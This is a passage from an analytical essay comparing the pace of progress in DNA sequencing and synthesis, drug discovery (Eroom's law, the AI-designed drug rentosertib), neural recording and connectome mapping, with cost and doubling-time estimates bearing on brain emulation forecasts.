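The cost had already fallen to about $3 million when the centres switched in January 2008, and within months it was about $750,000. Manufacturers then fitted more fragments onto each surface, much as chip makers had fitted more transistors onto each chip. This matches Kurzweil's account of successive S-curves.

The slowdown that followed also had a commercial cause. Rob Carlson, a biotechnology consultant and investor who has tracked DNA costs since the early 2000s, argued on his blog synthesis.cc (2014) that prices flattened mainly because Illumina had no serious competitor. If so, we can learn little about the physical limits of sequencing from the slow years after 2011.

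Cheap cameras and computers made the new machines practical, which supports the weak form of the tool claim. But computers had been getting steadily cheaper for decades, so they cannot explain a sudden 920-fold fall in the cost of sequencing. The fall came from new chemistry and from reading many fragments in parallel.

### Writing DNA

Laboratories can also write DNA, building a chosen sequence from individual bases. Carlson (2018), in *Competition and the Future of Reading and Writing DNA*, compares reading and writing by price per base and by the number of bases one person can process in a day. The comparison is useful because both technologies work on the same molecule and their developers could buy the same computers.

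Estimates of how fast writing DNA became cheaper differ. World Science Scholars' *The Synthetic Biology Revolution Summary* gives a price of $4 per base in 2003 and 4 cents in 2015, which means the price halved every 1.8 years. Carlson's *On DNA and Transistors* gives about 17 cents for 2014, using figures from GenScript, a large manufacturer of genes. From the same starting price, that means it halved every 2.4 years. Writing DNA became cheaper at roughly the pace of Moore's law, but its price never went through a period of much faster decline, as the price of sequencing did.

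The trend since then is unclear. Carlson's 2025 update notes that nobody has released a new synthesis machine, or performance figures for one, since 2008. Some companies build their own machines, which must have improved a good deal. They now make short strands in tiny volumes on arrays, at prices that people in the industry estimate at between a thousandth and a tenth of a cent per base. Prices are also a poor guide to costs, because companies have frequently sold DNA for less than it cost them to make (Carlson, synthesis.cc, 2022).

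Some of the difference between reading and writing DNA arises because errors are easier to correct in reading. A laboratory can read the same stretch 30 times and take the majority answer, but writing adds one base at a time, and a mistake stays in the strand. If each addition works 99.5 percent of the time, only 37 percent of strands 200 bases long come out correct. Demand matters too. In 2014 the world market for synthetic genes was only $137 million, and the market for short strands was $241 million. Carlson thinks writing won't progress faster until it has a much bigger use, probably storing data in DNA, whereas sequencing already has a booming market.

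A forecaster who knew only that reading and writing DNA both involve genetic information would have expected the two technologies to improve at similar rates. Brain mapping is more like writing DNA than reading it in that its market is small.

### Eroom's law

In 2012 Jack Scannell, then a drug-industry analyst, and three colleagues calculated how many new drugs US regulators had approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. The number had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, after "Moore" spelled backwards.

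Drug approvals per dollar of research spending had fallen about a hundredfold in total by 2010, according to Scannell's later essay for the OECD, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. Meanwhile the industry's tools improved enormously, as sequencing, automated testing of chemicals and computer-aided drug design appeared or became far cheaper. Regulators approved 20 to 30 new drugs a year for decades, while spending on research kept growing.

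The 2012 paper proposed four main causes. New drugs have to improve on a growing stock of good old ones, which the paper compared to having to write better songs than the Beatles. Regulators ask for more evidence after each safety failure. Companies tended to add staff and money to projects in the hope of finishing first. They also overestimated the value of testing huge numbers of molecules against a single biological target, and moved away from methods that worked better.

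In the later essay, Scannell gives most weight to the old drugs and to the quality of laboratory tests. When a patent expires, the drug becomes cheap but works as well as before. Such drugs made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and make up more than 90 percent now. Companies therefore turn to diseases that nobody can treat well, such as advanced Alzheimer's disease. For these diseases, tests in animals and cell cultures often predict human results poorly.

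A test that predicts poorly is hard to make up for with speed. Suppose that the true benefits of candidate drugs follow a bell curve, and that a company picks the candidate with the best test score. The expected benefit of its choice is

ρ × M(N)

where ρ is the correlation between test score and true benefit, and M(N) is the average highest score among N candidates, in standard deviations. M is 2.5 for 100 candidates and 3.9 for 10,000. With a ρ of 0.5, testing 100 candidates gives an expected benefit of 1.25. With a ρ of 0.3, testing 10,000 gives only 1.16. A hundred times as much testing does not make up for the worse test.

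Eroom's law does not measure how hard biology is. It counts drug approvals rather than improvements in health, so a vaccine that protects billions of people counts the same as a drug with a marginal benefit. Several of its causes also have no counterpart in brain emulation. New brain maps do not have to compete with cheap older ones, as new drugs do, and mapping preserved tissue needs no clinical trial. Poor tests are a problem in both fields, though, because modellers also need a reliable way to tell whether their model of a brain is right.

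### The partial recovery

The decline stopped around 2010. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (Ringel, Scannell and colleagues, 2020) documented a modest rise in approvals per research dollar, and the number of approvals a year has roughly doubled. In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 46 novel drugs, compared with an average of 38 a year since 2007.

Cheap sequencing contributed to this. Researchers can use genetic tests to find patients whose illness has the same cause, and can build laboratory tests that predict well for illnesses with a simple genetic cause. This is evidence for the tool claim, though the benefit took many years to appear and has been much smaller for common diseases. Many of the new drugs also treat few people, and half of the 2025 approvals had a special status for rare diseases.

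The consultancy Deloitte estimates that large drug companies' expected return on research rose from 4.3 percent in 2023 to 7.0 percent in 2025. Without one group of drugs for obesity and diabetes, however, it estimates that the return fell from 3.8 percent in 2024 to 2.9 percent in 2025. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review of the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 trials, puts the cost of each novel drug at over $3.5 billion and describes the recent improvements as transient. The long decline has at least paused, but these figures show nothing like the progress in sequencing.

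### Rentosertib

So far, AI has sped up choosing a drug's target and designing the molecule. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI for both steps in developing rentosertib, which targets a protein called TNIK. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within two to four years of diagnosis.

The company took about 18 months to go from the target to a candidate ready for safety testing, its researchers report in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* gives three to five years as typical. In a later trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air on average after 12 weeks, above the roughly 80 millilitres that doctors consider a meaningful change. This result is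 promising, but the trial was small and short.

In September 2026, Insilico Medicine dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval (Insilico Medicine, 2026). *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reports that the company expects to enroll the last of 320 patients in November 2028, have first results in December 2029 and receive approval in September 2030. Adding hospitals could speed up enrollment, but each patient would still have to take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks.

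Insilico identified the target at the end of 2019, so on this schedule the whole path takes almost eleven years. With a typical discovery stage, it would have taken twelve to just over fourteen years. AI made discovery two to three times as fast and shortened the whole path by an eighth to a quarter. Alex Zhavoronkov, the company's chief executive, told reporters that after the discovery stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic". Even if AI had found the molecule instantly, the path would still take more than nine years.

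AI could help much more by choosing drugs that are more likely to work. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach approval. If AI raised the success rate from one in ten to one in five, companies would need half as many trials per approved drug, even if each trial took as long as before. The research company IQVIA (2026) reports a credible signal of success among AI-enabled programs, and says most of the AI deals drug companies signed in 2025 were for discovery. Scannell expected only a modest effect in the near term, because AI had advanced most in chemistry, which is rarely the slow step, and because data on poorly understood diseases are too unreliable to train it well. He wrote before the large advances of 2025 and 2026, but better models do not by themselves produce better biological data. One drug in Phase 3 is too little evidence to show whether AI raises the success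 rate.

### From the genome to the brain

Critics of the Human Genome Project wrongly assumed that sequencing would stay slow, and Kurzweil is right that critics of brain scanning could be making the same mistake. Whether they are depends on how closely the brain resembles the genome.

DNA is a chain of letters, which a laboratory can sequence by copying it, cutting the copies at random and reading the pieces in any order. If one piece can't be read, the laboratory can use another copy. There is only one copy of each brain, so lost tissue can't be replaced in this way. A nerve fibre one millimetre long crosses more than 30,000 slices if each is 30 nanometres thick, and damage to a few neighbouring slices can make the fibre permanently impossible to trace. Sequencing laboratories can also fit their fragments to an existing human genome, because any two people's genomes are almost identical,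 but a map of one person's synapses can't be used to fill gaps in another's.

Imaging a brain would also produce far more data than sequencing a genome. Reading a genome 30 times over produces 90 billion letters, which take up about 22 gigabytes. Images of a human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would take up roughly 100 billion times as much space. A burst of progress like the one in 2008 is still possible, since laboratories can image many slices in parallel and someone may invent a much faster method. But the burst in sequencing depended on copying DNA cheaply and splitting it into fragments that could be read independently, and brain tissue can't be copied or split up in that way.

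Researchers sequencing the human genome also knew they had to produce three billion letters, each one of four possibilities, to an accepted standard of accuracy. They could therefore estimate how much remained and when they would finish. Brain researchers still disagree about what an emulation requires, so a faster scanner might record the wrong things.

In *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), the neurologist Steven Novella granted that Kurzweil had been right about the genome, but argued that it was an unusually favourable example because the last tenth was as easy to read as the first. He thought that understanding the brain gets harder as researchers go deeper, and that this can cancel out exponential progress in their tools. His example was speech recognition, which had improved more and more slowly.

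Both of Novella's examples now look wrong. Speech recognition improved greatly in the following decade, once neural networks had enough data and computing power. This favours Kurzweil, since more computing helped to overcome what looked like a lasting barrier. But researchers did not finish sequencing the last 8 percent of the genome until 2022, nearly two decades after the project officially ended, because it was full of long repeated stretches that they could not piece together from short fragments. That delay favours the sceptics, since even a simple chain of letters had a last part that was much harder than the rest.

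Kurzweil has also used the genome to argue that the brain is simpler than it looks. He estimated that the genome holds about 50 million bytes of information after compression, and argued that this limits how complex the brain's design can be before the brain interacts with its surroundings. Novella replied that no brain exists without that interaction, because the brain wires itself in response to sight, movement and language. Even if Kurzweil were right about the basic design, an emulation of a particular person would need the connections shaped by that person's life, which the genome doesn't contain.

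Reading DNA has also proved much easier than using it. Genome sequencing has been cheap for more than a decade, but drug companies have made gains mostly in diseases with simple genetic causes. A complete map of the brain's wiring could likewise arrive long before anyone can turn it into a working model.

However, emulation might need less understanding than drug discovery. A drug developer has to predict what a new molecule will do in a sick person, while someone emulating a brain could copy its parts and connections without knowing how they produce thought. They would still need recordings of how each type of neuron responds to its inputs.

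## How fast the recording of living brains improves

Neurons signal by firing spikes, electrical pulses that last about two milliseconds. Many fire only a few times a second, but some can fire 500 times a second, so recording every spike requires measuring each neuron about 1,000 times a second. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded single spikes from more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. Even in the worm *C. elegans*, researchers have recorded only about half of the neurons at once.

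### Three ways to record neurons

Electrodes are the oldest tool. A metal contact near a neuron picks up the small voltage change that each spike causes and can time it to within a millisecond. Modern probes such as Neuropixels are silicon needles with hundreds or thousands of contacts. Each contact can pick up several neurons at once, so software has to use the shapes of the spikes to work out which neuron fired, which is called spike sorting. Electrodes can distinguish neurons only within about 50 micrometres, according to *Emerging Penetrating Neural Electrodes*, so a probe samples a narrow column of tissue. A probe can also have more contacts than it can record from at once. The monkey version of Neuropixels described in *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* has 4,416 contacts, of which researchers can read 384 at a time.

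Calcium imaging covers far more neurons. Calcium rises inside a neuron when it fires, so researchers give neurons a protein that glows more brightly when calcium rises, then film them through a microscope. Alipasha Vaziri and coworkers have recorded one million neurons in a mouse this way. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (Urai, Doiron and colleagues, 2021) estimates that this is about a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. But calcium takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to fall again, so spikes in quick succession blur together. At this scale, the microscope also reads each neuron only about twice a second, according to *Multiregion neuronal activity*.

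Voltage imaging uses proteins that respond directly to a neuron's voltage, so it can show single spikes. Since 2008, recordings have grown from hundreds of neurons to tens of thousands. The largest are in larval zebrafish, which are transparent. Faster readings leave less time to collect light, so the proteins have to be brighter, and recordings are still short.

| Method | Neurons recorded at once | Speed | What it gives up |
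|---|---|---|---|
| Electrode probes | Hundreds to several thousand | Single spikes | Coverage |
| Calcium imaging | About 1 million (mouse) | Often 1 to 30 readings a second | Spike timing and depth |
| Voltage imaging | Tens of thousands (larval zebrafish) | Near single spikes | Duration |

Most large recordings also require the animal's head to be held still, and even the longest cover less than a hundredth of its life.

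Counting only neurons overstates calcium imaging's lead over electrodes. Zanichelli and colleagues use a fairer measure, which multiplies the number of neurons by the number of readings per second from each, capped at 200. Calcium imaging that reads a million neurons twice a second gives 2 million readings per second, while electrodes recording 5,000 neurons at the cap give 1 million. By this measure, the best recordings capture roughly 100 times as much data per second as the best did in 2008, a doubling every 2.6 years.

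### The seven-year doubling

The longest record of progress is for electrodes. In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording collected 56 studies going back to the 1950s and plotted the largest number of neurons that researchers had recorded at once. The number had doubled every 7.4 years, give or take 0.4, according to *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*. At that rate it grows roughly a hundredfold in fifty years, while a quantity that doubles every two years grows 33 million-fold.

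Stevenson and Kording projected in 2011 that researchers would be able to record about 1,000 neurons at once by 2026. The projection was slightly too low. *Capturing the Electrical Activity of all Cortical Neurons* (Kaszás, Meszéna and colleagues, 2025), a review of electrode studies, lists two that recorded about 1,400 neurons each, and the largest electrode recordings now reach several thousand.

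Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording* keeps a running list of electrode recordings and still gives a doubling time of about seven years in its summary. The neuroscience blog xcorr reports that Stevenson later revised the figure to six years, and then to between 4.5 and 5.6 years, depending on the statistical assumptions.

The blog's own analysis suggests progress is speeding up. A model with a constant growth rate gave a doubling time of 4.5 years, but one that let the rate change over time fitted the data better and gave a current doubling time of 3.6 years. If progress followed that curve, electrodes would record about a million neurons at once by 2045. The estimates disagree partly because they use different methods. The usual straight-line fit gives a small early recording as much weight as a large recent one, while xcorr's method gives more weight to large counts and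 therefore to recent progress.

For optical imaging, xcorr estimated that the number of neurons recorded doubles in just under two years, but warned that new data could change this estimate a lot. It attributed the pace to the markets for phone cameras and fibre-optic equipment, which had made good light sensors very cheap. This is the best evidence for Kurzweil's view in neural recording, because the number of neurons recorded has grown about as fast as the number of transistors on a chip, partly thanks to components from other industries. But the imaging record is shorter than the electrode record, and the count doesn't reflect that microscopes get slower as they cover more neurons.

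### What extra neurons add

Understanding grows more slowly than the number of neurons recorded. Stevenson and Kording tested how well the activity of other neurons predicted when a given neuron would fire. In data from the motor and visual cortex, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of neurons recorded, so each doubling added about the same amount. If that pattern held, exponential growth in the number of neurons recorded would improve predictions only linearly over time. The pattern should eventually end, because accuracy levels off once a recording includes most of the neurons that influence the one being predicted.

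A reply to Kurzweil in Boing Boing (2011) argued more broadly that knowledge of brain function grows linearly, through small studies rather than huge data sets. Its example was the Allen Brain Atlas, which shows where almost every gene is active in the mouse brain. Researchers found the atlas very useful, but it had led to few sudden insights.

That is an impression rather than a measurement, and large recordings have since produced some surprises. Urai and colleagues describe a study of about 30,000 mouse neurons in which only 18 percent of those in the main visual area responded to the striped patterns that researchers often use as a test. Other large recordings showed that an animal's fidgeting affects neurons across much of the cortex, even while the animal performs a task it knows well. Earlier researchers usually picked neurons that responded strongly to their chosen stimulus, so they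 were likely to miss both results.

### Extrapolating to a whole brain

The neurotechnologist Sumner Norman started from 10,000 neurons, an optimistic number for electrodes, and applied the 7.4-year doubling time. The human brain has 86 billion neurons, 8.6 million times as many. Recording all of them would take 23 doublings, or about 160 years at seven years each.

Other starting points and doubling times give very different answers:

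| Starting point and target | Doublings | At 7 years each | At 3.6 years each | At 2 years each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 neurons to a human brain | 28.7 | 201 years | 103 years | 57 years |
| 10,000 neurons to a human brain | 23.0 | 161 years | 83 years | 46 years |
| 1 million neurons to a human brain | 16.4 | 115 years | 59 years | 33 years |
| 1 million neurons to a mouse brain | 6.1 | 43 years | 22 years | 12 years |

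The first row starts from 202 neurons, the largest human recording in Kaszás and colleagues' review. The million-neuron rows start from calcium imaging in mice, so they hold only if the method works throughout a much larger brain and its slow readings are acceptable.

These figures describe past growth, and future growth could be faster or slower. Stevenson and Kording's trend covers electrodes, so a forecaster who relied on it in 2011 would have missed the rise of imaging to a million neurons. Another new method could speed up growth again, and the doubling time may also keep shrinking, as xcorr's analysis suggests. But growth could stop long before anyone records a whole brain, because living tissue can take only so much equipment, heat and light. Zanichelli and colleagues name 100 million neurons as a goal for the next decade. Getting there from one million in ten years would require doubling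 every 18 months, which is faster than even the imaging trend.

### Heat, wires and scattered light

Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues (2013) estimated, in *Physical principles for scalable neural recording*, what several methods would need to record every neuron in a mouse brain 1,000 times a second. They called their estimates first approximations, but the estimates show which obstacles are largest.

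Recording neurons with a microscope can overheat the brain. Brain tissue can tolerate a rise of about 2 °C for some hours, so equipment can release only about 40 milliwatts into a mouse brain. Two-photon microscopy, a common way to image neurons below the surface, makes them glow with very short laser pulses. Giving each of 100 million neurons a 0.1-nanojoule pulse 1,000 times a second would take 10 watts, or 250 times the limit. Fluorescent particles that absorb the light more efficiently could cut this to about 100 milliwatts, which is still too much for continuous use. Short experiments are easier, because the brain takes two to three minutes to warm up fully.

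Brain tissue also scatters light. Visible light travels only 25 to 200 micrometres before it scatters, which limits ordinary fluorescence imaging to the top few hundred micrometres of tissue. Some infrared light reaches one to two millimetres, about the thickness of the mouse cortex but far short of the whole brain. Marblestone and colleagues suggest developing proteins that glow in infrared, shaping the light beam to cancel the scattering, or placing tiny optical fibres close to the neurons. The fibres would solve the depth problem but take up space in the brain.

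Electrodes face a different difficulty. The voltage from a spike falls exponentially with distance, so the greatest distance at which an electrode can detect a neuron is approximately

r = 28 micrometres × ln(S)

where S is the ratio between the signal right next to the neuron and the background noise. With S at 100, close to the best for equipment at the time, r is about 130 micrometres. Making S ten times better extends it only to about 190. An exponential improvement in electronics would therefore add only a fixed distance at each step.

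The number of electrodes needed to record a whole mouse brain depends mostly on spike sorting, which is the use of software to separate the signals of different neurons. If it could separate all of the roughly 800 neurons within range of each electrode, 130,000 electrodes would be enough, but the signals overlap too much. Marblestone and colleagues put the theoretical limit at about 100 neurons per electrode, which requires 750,000 electrodes, and the practical limit at about 10, which requires 7.5 million. If each electrode had its own wire and the wires filled no more than 1 percent of the brain, each wire could be at most 0.4 micrometres thick. Chip-making methods can produce wires that thin, so the volume of the wires alone does not rule out recording the whole brain.

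Moving the data out of the brain is also hard. One bit per neuron per millisecond comes to 75 billion bits a second, which Marblestone and colleagues round up to 100 billion. Compression might reduce this by a factor of 10 to 100. Radio transmitters inside the brain would use too much power to send this much data, but infrared light or ultrasound might work because they can carry many separate streams at once. Implanted electronics would also have to become 100 to 1,000 times more energy-efficient than they were in 2013. Progress in chips could help most with this obstacle, although chips no longer gain efficiency automatically as transistors shrink.

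### Getting electrodes into the brain

David Kleinfeld and colleagues revisited the question in 2019, after two workshops described in UC San Diego's *wired to think*. They considered the strength of existing materials, the signals electrodes can pick up, the space between cells and the heat from electronics. They concluded that rigid electrodes should be able to record essentially every neuron in the cortex, but would require materials and manufacturing methods that probe makers do not normally use. Their conclusion covers only the cortex, and nobody has built such a device.

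Kaszás and colleagues are more pessimistic, because pushing electrodes into the brain kills neurons. They compare designs by the number of neurons destroyed per neuron recorded, which they call the "butcher number". To record nearly all neurons in a region, they want it below 0.05. In one study, a Neuropixels probe recorded 200 neurons and destroyed an estimated 927, a ratio of 4.6. The arrays of short needles that surgeons have implanted in several patients have ratios between about 190 and 290. The best design in the review has a ratio of 1.5, but it recorded only 20 neurons. All these ratios are at least 30 times the target, though they are rough estimates based on the size of the probes and the way surgeons insert them, not counts of dead cells.

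If each electrode can distinguish the signals of three neurons, a realistic number today, recording every neuron in one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex takes about 30,700 electrodes. At 50 electrodes per needle, that is more than 600 needles, none thicker than 4.6 micrometres. Needles this thin bend easily when pushed into the brain. Shrinking the electrodes further would not help much, because the supports and wiring take up most of a probe's volume. Kaszás and colleagues conclude that recording every neuron in the cortex will require fundamentally new approaches.

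Some proposals avoid pushing millions of wires into the brain. *Multiplexed neural recording along a single optical fiber via optical reflectometry* outlines a fibre that could carry signals from tens of thousands of recording sites and might reach them through the brain's blood vessels. A more radical idea is to have an enzyme in each neuron copy DNA with more or fewer errors depending on the neuron's activity, so that researchers can read the record from the DNA afterwards. Marblestone and colleagues found that this seems physically possible, but that timing the record to the millisecond would be difficult. In *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, Kording (2011), who also coauthored the seven-year trend, thought that molecular biology might advance even faster than computers and make interpreting data the bottleneck instead of collecting it.

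### Kurzweil's claim about scanners

Kurzweil's case for fast progress relied partly on scanners that work from outside the skull. A September 2000 article in the magazine Business 2.0 gave his figures at the time, with scanning speed doubling every 26 months and "brain scanning resolution (per unit volume)" every 12. In a mailing-list post, *RE: trends in brain imaging*, mez (2001) doubted the numbers and asked Kurzweil for evidence. In 2005 Kurzweil repeated the 12-month figure for non-invasive scanners and published a chart of it. His references included an economic history of CT scanners and a study that used an unusually powerful MRI magnet to image the human head.

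The claim is more modest than it sounds because the doubling is "per unit volume." A scanner divides the brain into small cubes, and halving a cube's volume shortens each side by only 21 percent. Yearly doubling by volume therefore halves the width of the smallest visible detail every three years.

Even so, the trend cannot have continued. In 2005, functional MRI (fMRI), the most widely used method for watching activity in the living human brain, measured it in cubes one to three millimetres wide. If the number of cubes in a given volume had doubled every year, they would have become 128 times narrower by 2026, or 8 to 23 micrometres wide. In the mouse cortex, a cube 22 micrometres wide contains one neuron on average, so fMRI would now be close to showing single cells. Zanichelli and colleagues write that it still cannot do so, and they discuss it only briefly because it lacks the detail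 that emulation requires.

Physical limits would have stopped the trend anyway. MRI detects signals from hydrogen in water, and water molecules drift during the measurement. Marblestone and colleagues calculate that this limits resolution to about 40 micrometres, with one image roughly every 100 milliseconds. Starting from one millimetre in 2005, a yearly doubling of resolution by volume would have reached that limit in about 14 years. fMRI also measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity slowly and indirectly, so sharper images would show the blood supply in finer detail but would still not show spikes.

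Other non-invasive methods have different weaknesses. Sensors outside the head can follow the brain's electrical or magnetic activity millisecond by millisecond, but they blur together signals from large groups of neurons. Ultrasound would need frequencies of about 100 megahertz to show single cells, but brain tissue and bone absorb too much ultrasound at those frequencies.

Kurzweil thought the scanners of 2005 were too limited to reverse engineer the brain. He expected better methods to replace them, including optical imaging, which he noted required surgery and so was used mainly in animals. Optical imaging has since improved about as fast as he hoped, but mostly in mice and small transparent animals. To record from people, researchers must still choose between scanners that cover the whole brain but don't show single neurons and electrodes that record a few hundred neurons at most.

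## How fast the mapping of brain wiring improves

Laboratories that map brain wiring use preserved tissue, which doesn't overheat, move or die. They therefore avoid most of the limits on recording living brains and can image the same sample for years. The largest complete map has grown from about 300 neurons in 1986 to about 166,700 in 2026. A mouse brain has 70 million neurons, and most of the cost of mapping them all would go to people who correct the mapping software's mistakes.

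### From tissue to map

Making a connectome takes six steps, and only two of them are pure computation.

| Step | What happens | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing | Chemicals preserve the brain, and heavy metals such as osmium make cell borders visible | Physical |
| Slicing | A diamond knife cuts slices up to 100 nanometres thick, or a beam of ions strips off thinner layers | Physical |
| Imaging | Electron microscopes photograph each slice or each newly exposed surface | Physical |
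| Aligning | Software lines up neighbouring images | Computation |
| Tracing | Software works out which points belong to the same neuron and finds the synapses | Computation |
| Proofreading | People find and correct the tracing errors, with help from software | Human labour |

Even a fly's nervous system is slow to image. The team that mapped a male fly's brain and nerve cord (the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord) ran seven microscopes for 13 months, according to *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*. The microscopes recorded 160 trillion voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, from 0.082 cubic millimetres of tissue, which is about 670,000 voxels per second each. Another type of microscope scans with 91 electron beams at once and averages 100 to 200 million voxels per second after downtime, Zanichelli and colleagues report. Twenty of these microscopes would need about four years to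 image a mouse brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres.

*ConnectomeBench* (2025) divides the mistakes of tracing software into split errors, which break one neuron into pieces, and merge errors, which join parts of different neurons. Even rare mistakes matter, because nerve fibres are so long. Suppose software follows a fibre correctly from one slice to the next 99.99 percent of the time. Its chance of following the fibre through 30,000 slices, or about a millimetre, without a mistake is 0.9999^30,000, which is 5 percent. If the error rate falls tenfold, the chance rises to 74 percent. Better software can therefore bring little benefit for years and then remove most of the need for corrections.

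Proofreading the male fly's wiring map took an estimated 44 person-years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 32 minutes per neuron. Mouse neurons are larger and have more branches, and correcting the nearby branches of one pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the cortex, takes about 40 hours.

### The maps so far

| Year | Map | Neurons | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | *C. elegans*, a worm | About 300 | Complete, traced by hand |
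| 2020 | Part of a female fly's brain | 25,000 | Complete |
| 2024 | A whole female fly's brain | 140,000 | Complete |
| 2025 | One cubic millimetre of mouse cortex | About 120,000 | About 1,700 neurons |
| 2026 | A male fly's brain and nerve cord | 166,700 | Complete |

Mapping the worm's wiring took more than ten years, according to Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains*, and the map combines several animals. When researchers at the Janelia laboratory in Virginia began work on the fly, Gerald Rubin estimated that tracing every connection by hand would take 250 people two decades. HHMI, the medical institute that runs Janelia, reported in 2020 that better microscopes and tracing software had made the work far faster. The 2024 map of the female fly's brain required 21 million images, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026).

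The male fly's map, published in September 2026, has more neurons than any earlier one (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). No larger complete map appears to have come out by early December. Another team has imaged a female fly's brain and nerve cord together, in 7,010 slices, and expected to find about 160,000 neurons (*Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*). The next complete map may be of a larval zebrafish, which would be the first for an animal with a backbone. The researchers hoped to finish it in 2026, but in September Januszewski and Jain still described the fully proofread map as upcoming.

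Even a complete map contains errors. In the map of the male fly, about 18 percent of the synaptic contacts the software detected were false, and it missed about 19 percent of the real ones. Researchers can still study strong connections, since these consist of many synapses, but weak ones are less certain.

From 1986 to 2026, the number of neurons in the largest complete wiring map doubled about every 4.4 years. At that rate, a complete map of a mouse brain would arrive in the mid-2060s and one of a human brain after 2100. But growth was very uneven. The record rose more than fivefold between 2020 and 2024 and by only a fifth over the next two years, partly because researchers had finished the fly brain and the mouse brain is several hundred times larger.

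The mouse sample from 2025 covers about 0.2 percent of a mouse brain, and fewer than 2 percent of its neurons are fully proofread. About 1,500 neurons needed over a million manual corrections, or roughly 700 each, according to Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*. A US government programme aims to scan about one-thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

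### Cost per neuron

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the worm's map cost $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars and that recent larval zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. The cost therefore fell 165-fold in 39 years, halving about every 5.3 years. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and mapping a human brain $8.6 trillion.

These two figures are a poor basis for a trend. The worm project cost about $5 million, and a zebrafish project at $100 per neuron would cost about $10 million. Much of the fall in cost per neuron therefore comes from spreading a similar budget over 300 times as many neurons. The zebrafish figure is also an estimate for unfinished work. Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody can yet draw a precise historical trend for reconstruction methods, because projects differ in image quality, computing power and the neurons they choose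 to trace.

Neurons also differ too much between animals to serve as a unit of cost. The male fly's nervous system takes up about 490 cubic micrometres per neuron, and a mouse brain about 7,100, so a mouse neuron requires about 15 times as much imaging at the same resolution. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron for rodents. He calculates that to map a whole brain for about $1 billion, the full cost would have to fall to $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent for a human. If the cost started at $1,000 and halved every 5.3 years, it would reach $10 in 35 years and one cent in 88.

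A comparison within one species gives a much faster rate. In a fly study from 2018, tracing by hand took about 11.2 hours per neuron. Mapping the male fly took 32 minutes per neuron, 21 times less, so labour per neuron halved every 1.8 years. This is as fast as Moore's law and is the best evidence in brain mapping for the common-rate claim. But it is based on only two projects, and much of the gain came from replacing hand tracing with software, which can happen only once. Further gains have to come from reducing the software's mistakes.

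### The price of a mouse brain

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, published a plan for mapping a whole mouse brain. According to Schons, it estimated that imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and proofreading $7 billion to $21 billion. Twenty electron microscopes would run for about five years and produce some 500 petabytes of images, and the project could take 17 years. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that the proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years.

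E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit that develops mapping methods, adapted the estimate and added $800 million for aligning and tracing. Proofreading accounts for 86 to 95 percent of the total by E11 Bio's own figures, although it wrote that the share is more than 95 percent.

Even that may be too low for proofreading. Wellcome's figures imply $100 to $300 and about three hours per neuron, while a pyramidal cell takes 40 hours to proofread. Many mouse neurons are simpler than pyramidal cells, so the average should be below 40 hours. But at Schons's $1,000 per neuron, proofreading a mouse brain would cost $70 billion.

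These budgets provide a test of the tool claim. If cheaper computing made aligning and tracing free, the mouse map would cost only 4 to 10 percent less, so the price of computing matters little by itself. Software that replaces human proofreaders matters far more, and cheap computing helped make that software possible.

### Software that corrects its own mistakes

PATHFINDER, a system Google released in 2025, starts from fragments of neurons and generates many ways to join them. A second neural network, trained on thousands of checked neurons, then evaluates whether each result looks like a real neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues report that PATHFINDER made proofreading 84 times as fast on high-quality images of mouse tissue, but caution that other laboratories still need to confirm this on other data.

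How much work it would save depends on what it is compared with. Schons puts its speed at 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. If that means an hour of human proofreading, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 person-years. Wellcome's figure of 100,000 person-years is 27 times as large, so the 84-fold figure must be based on a higher estimate than Wellcome's.

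The table shows how each gain would change the cost of mapping a mouse brain, assuming $300 million for imaging and $800 million for aligning and tracing.

| Proofreading | Its cost | Total cost | Its share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated in 2023 | $7–21 billion | $8.1–22.1 billion | 86–95% |
| 27 times cheaper | $0.26–0.78 billion | $1.4–1.9 billion | 19–41% |
| 84 times cheaper | $0.08–0.25 billion | $1.2–1.4 billion | 7–19% |
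| Free | $0 | $1.1 billion | 0% |

Once proofreading is this cheap, aligning and tracing become the largest expense, which cheaper computing directly reduces. If their cost halved every two years, it would fall from $800 million to $25 million in ten years. With free proofreading, the total would then be $325 million, nearly all of it for imaging. Imaging would also become the longest step, taking about five years with 20 microscopes. Buying more microscopes, at $500,000 to $10 million each, could shorten it.

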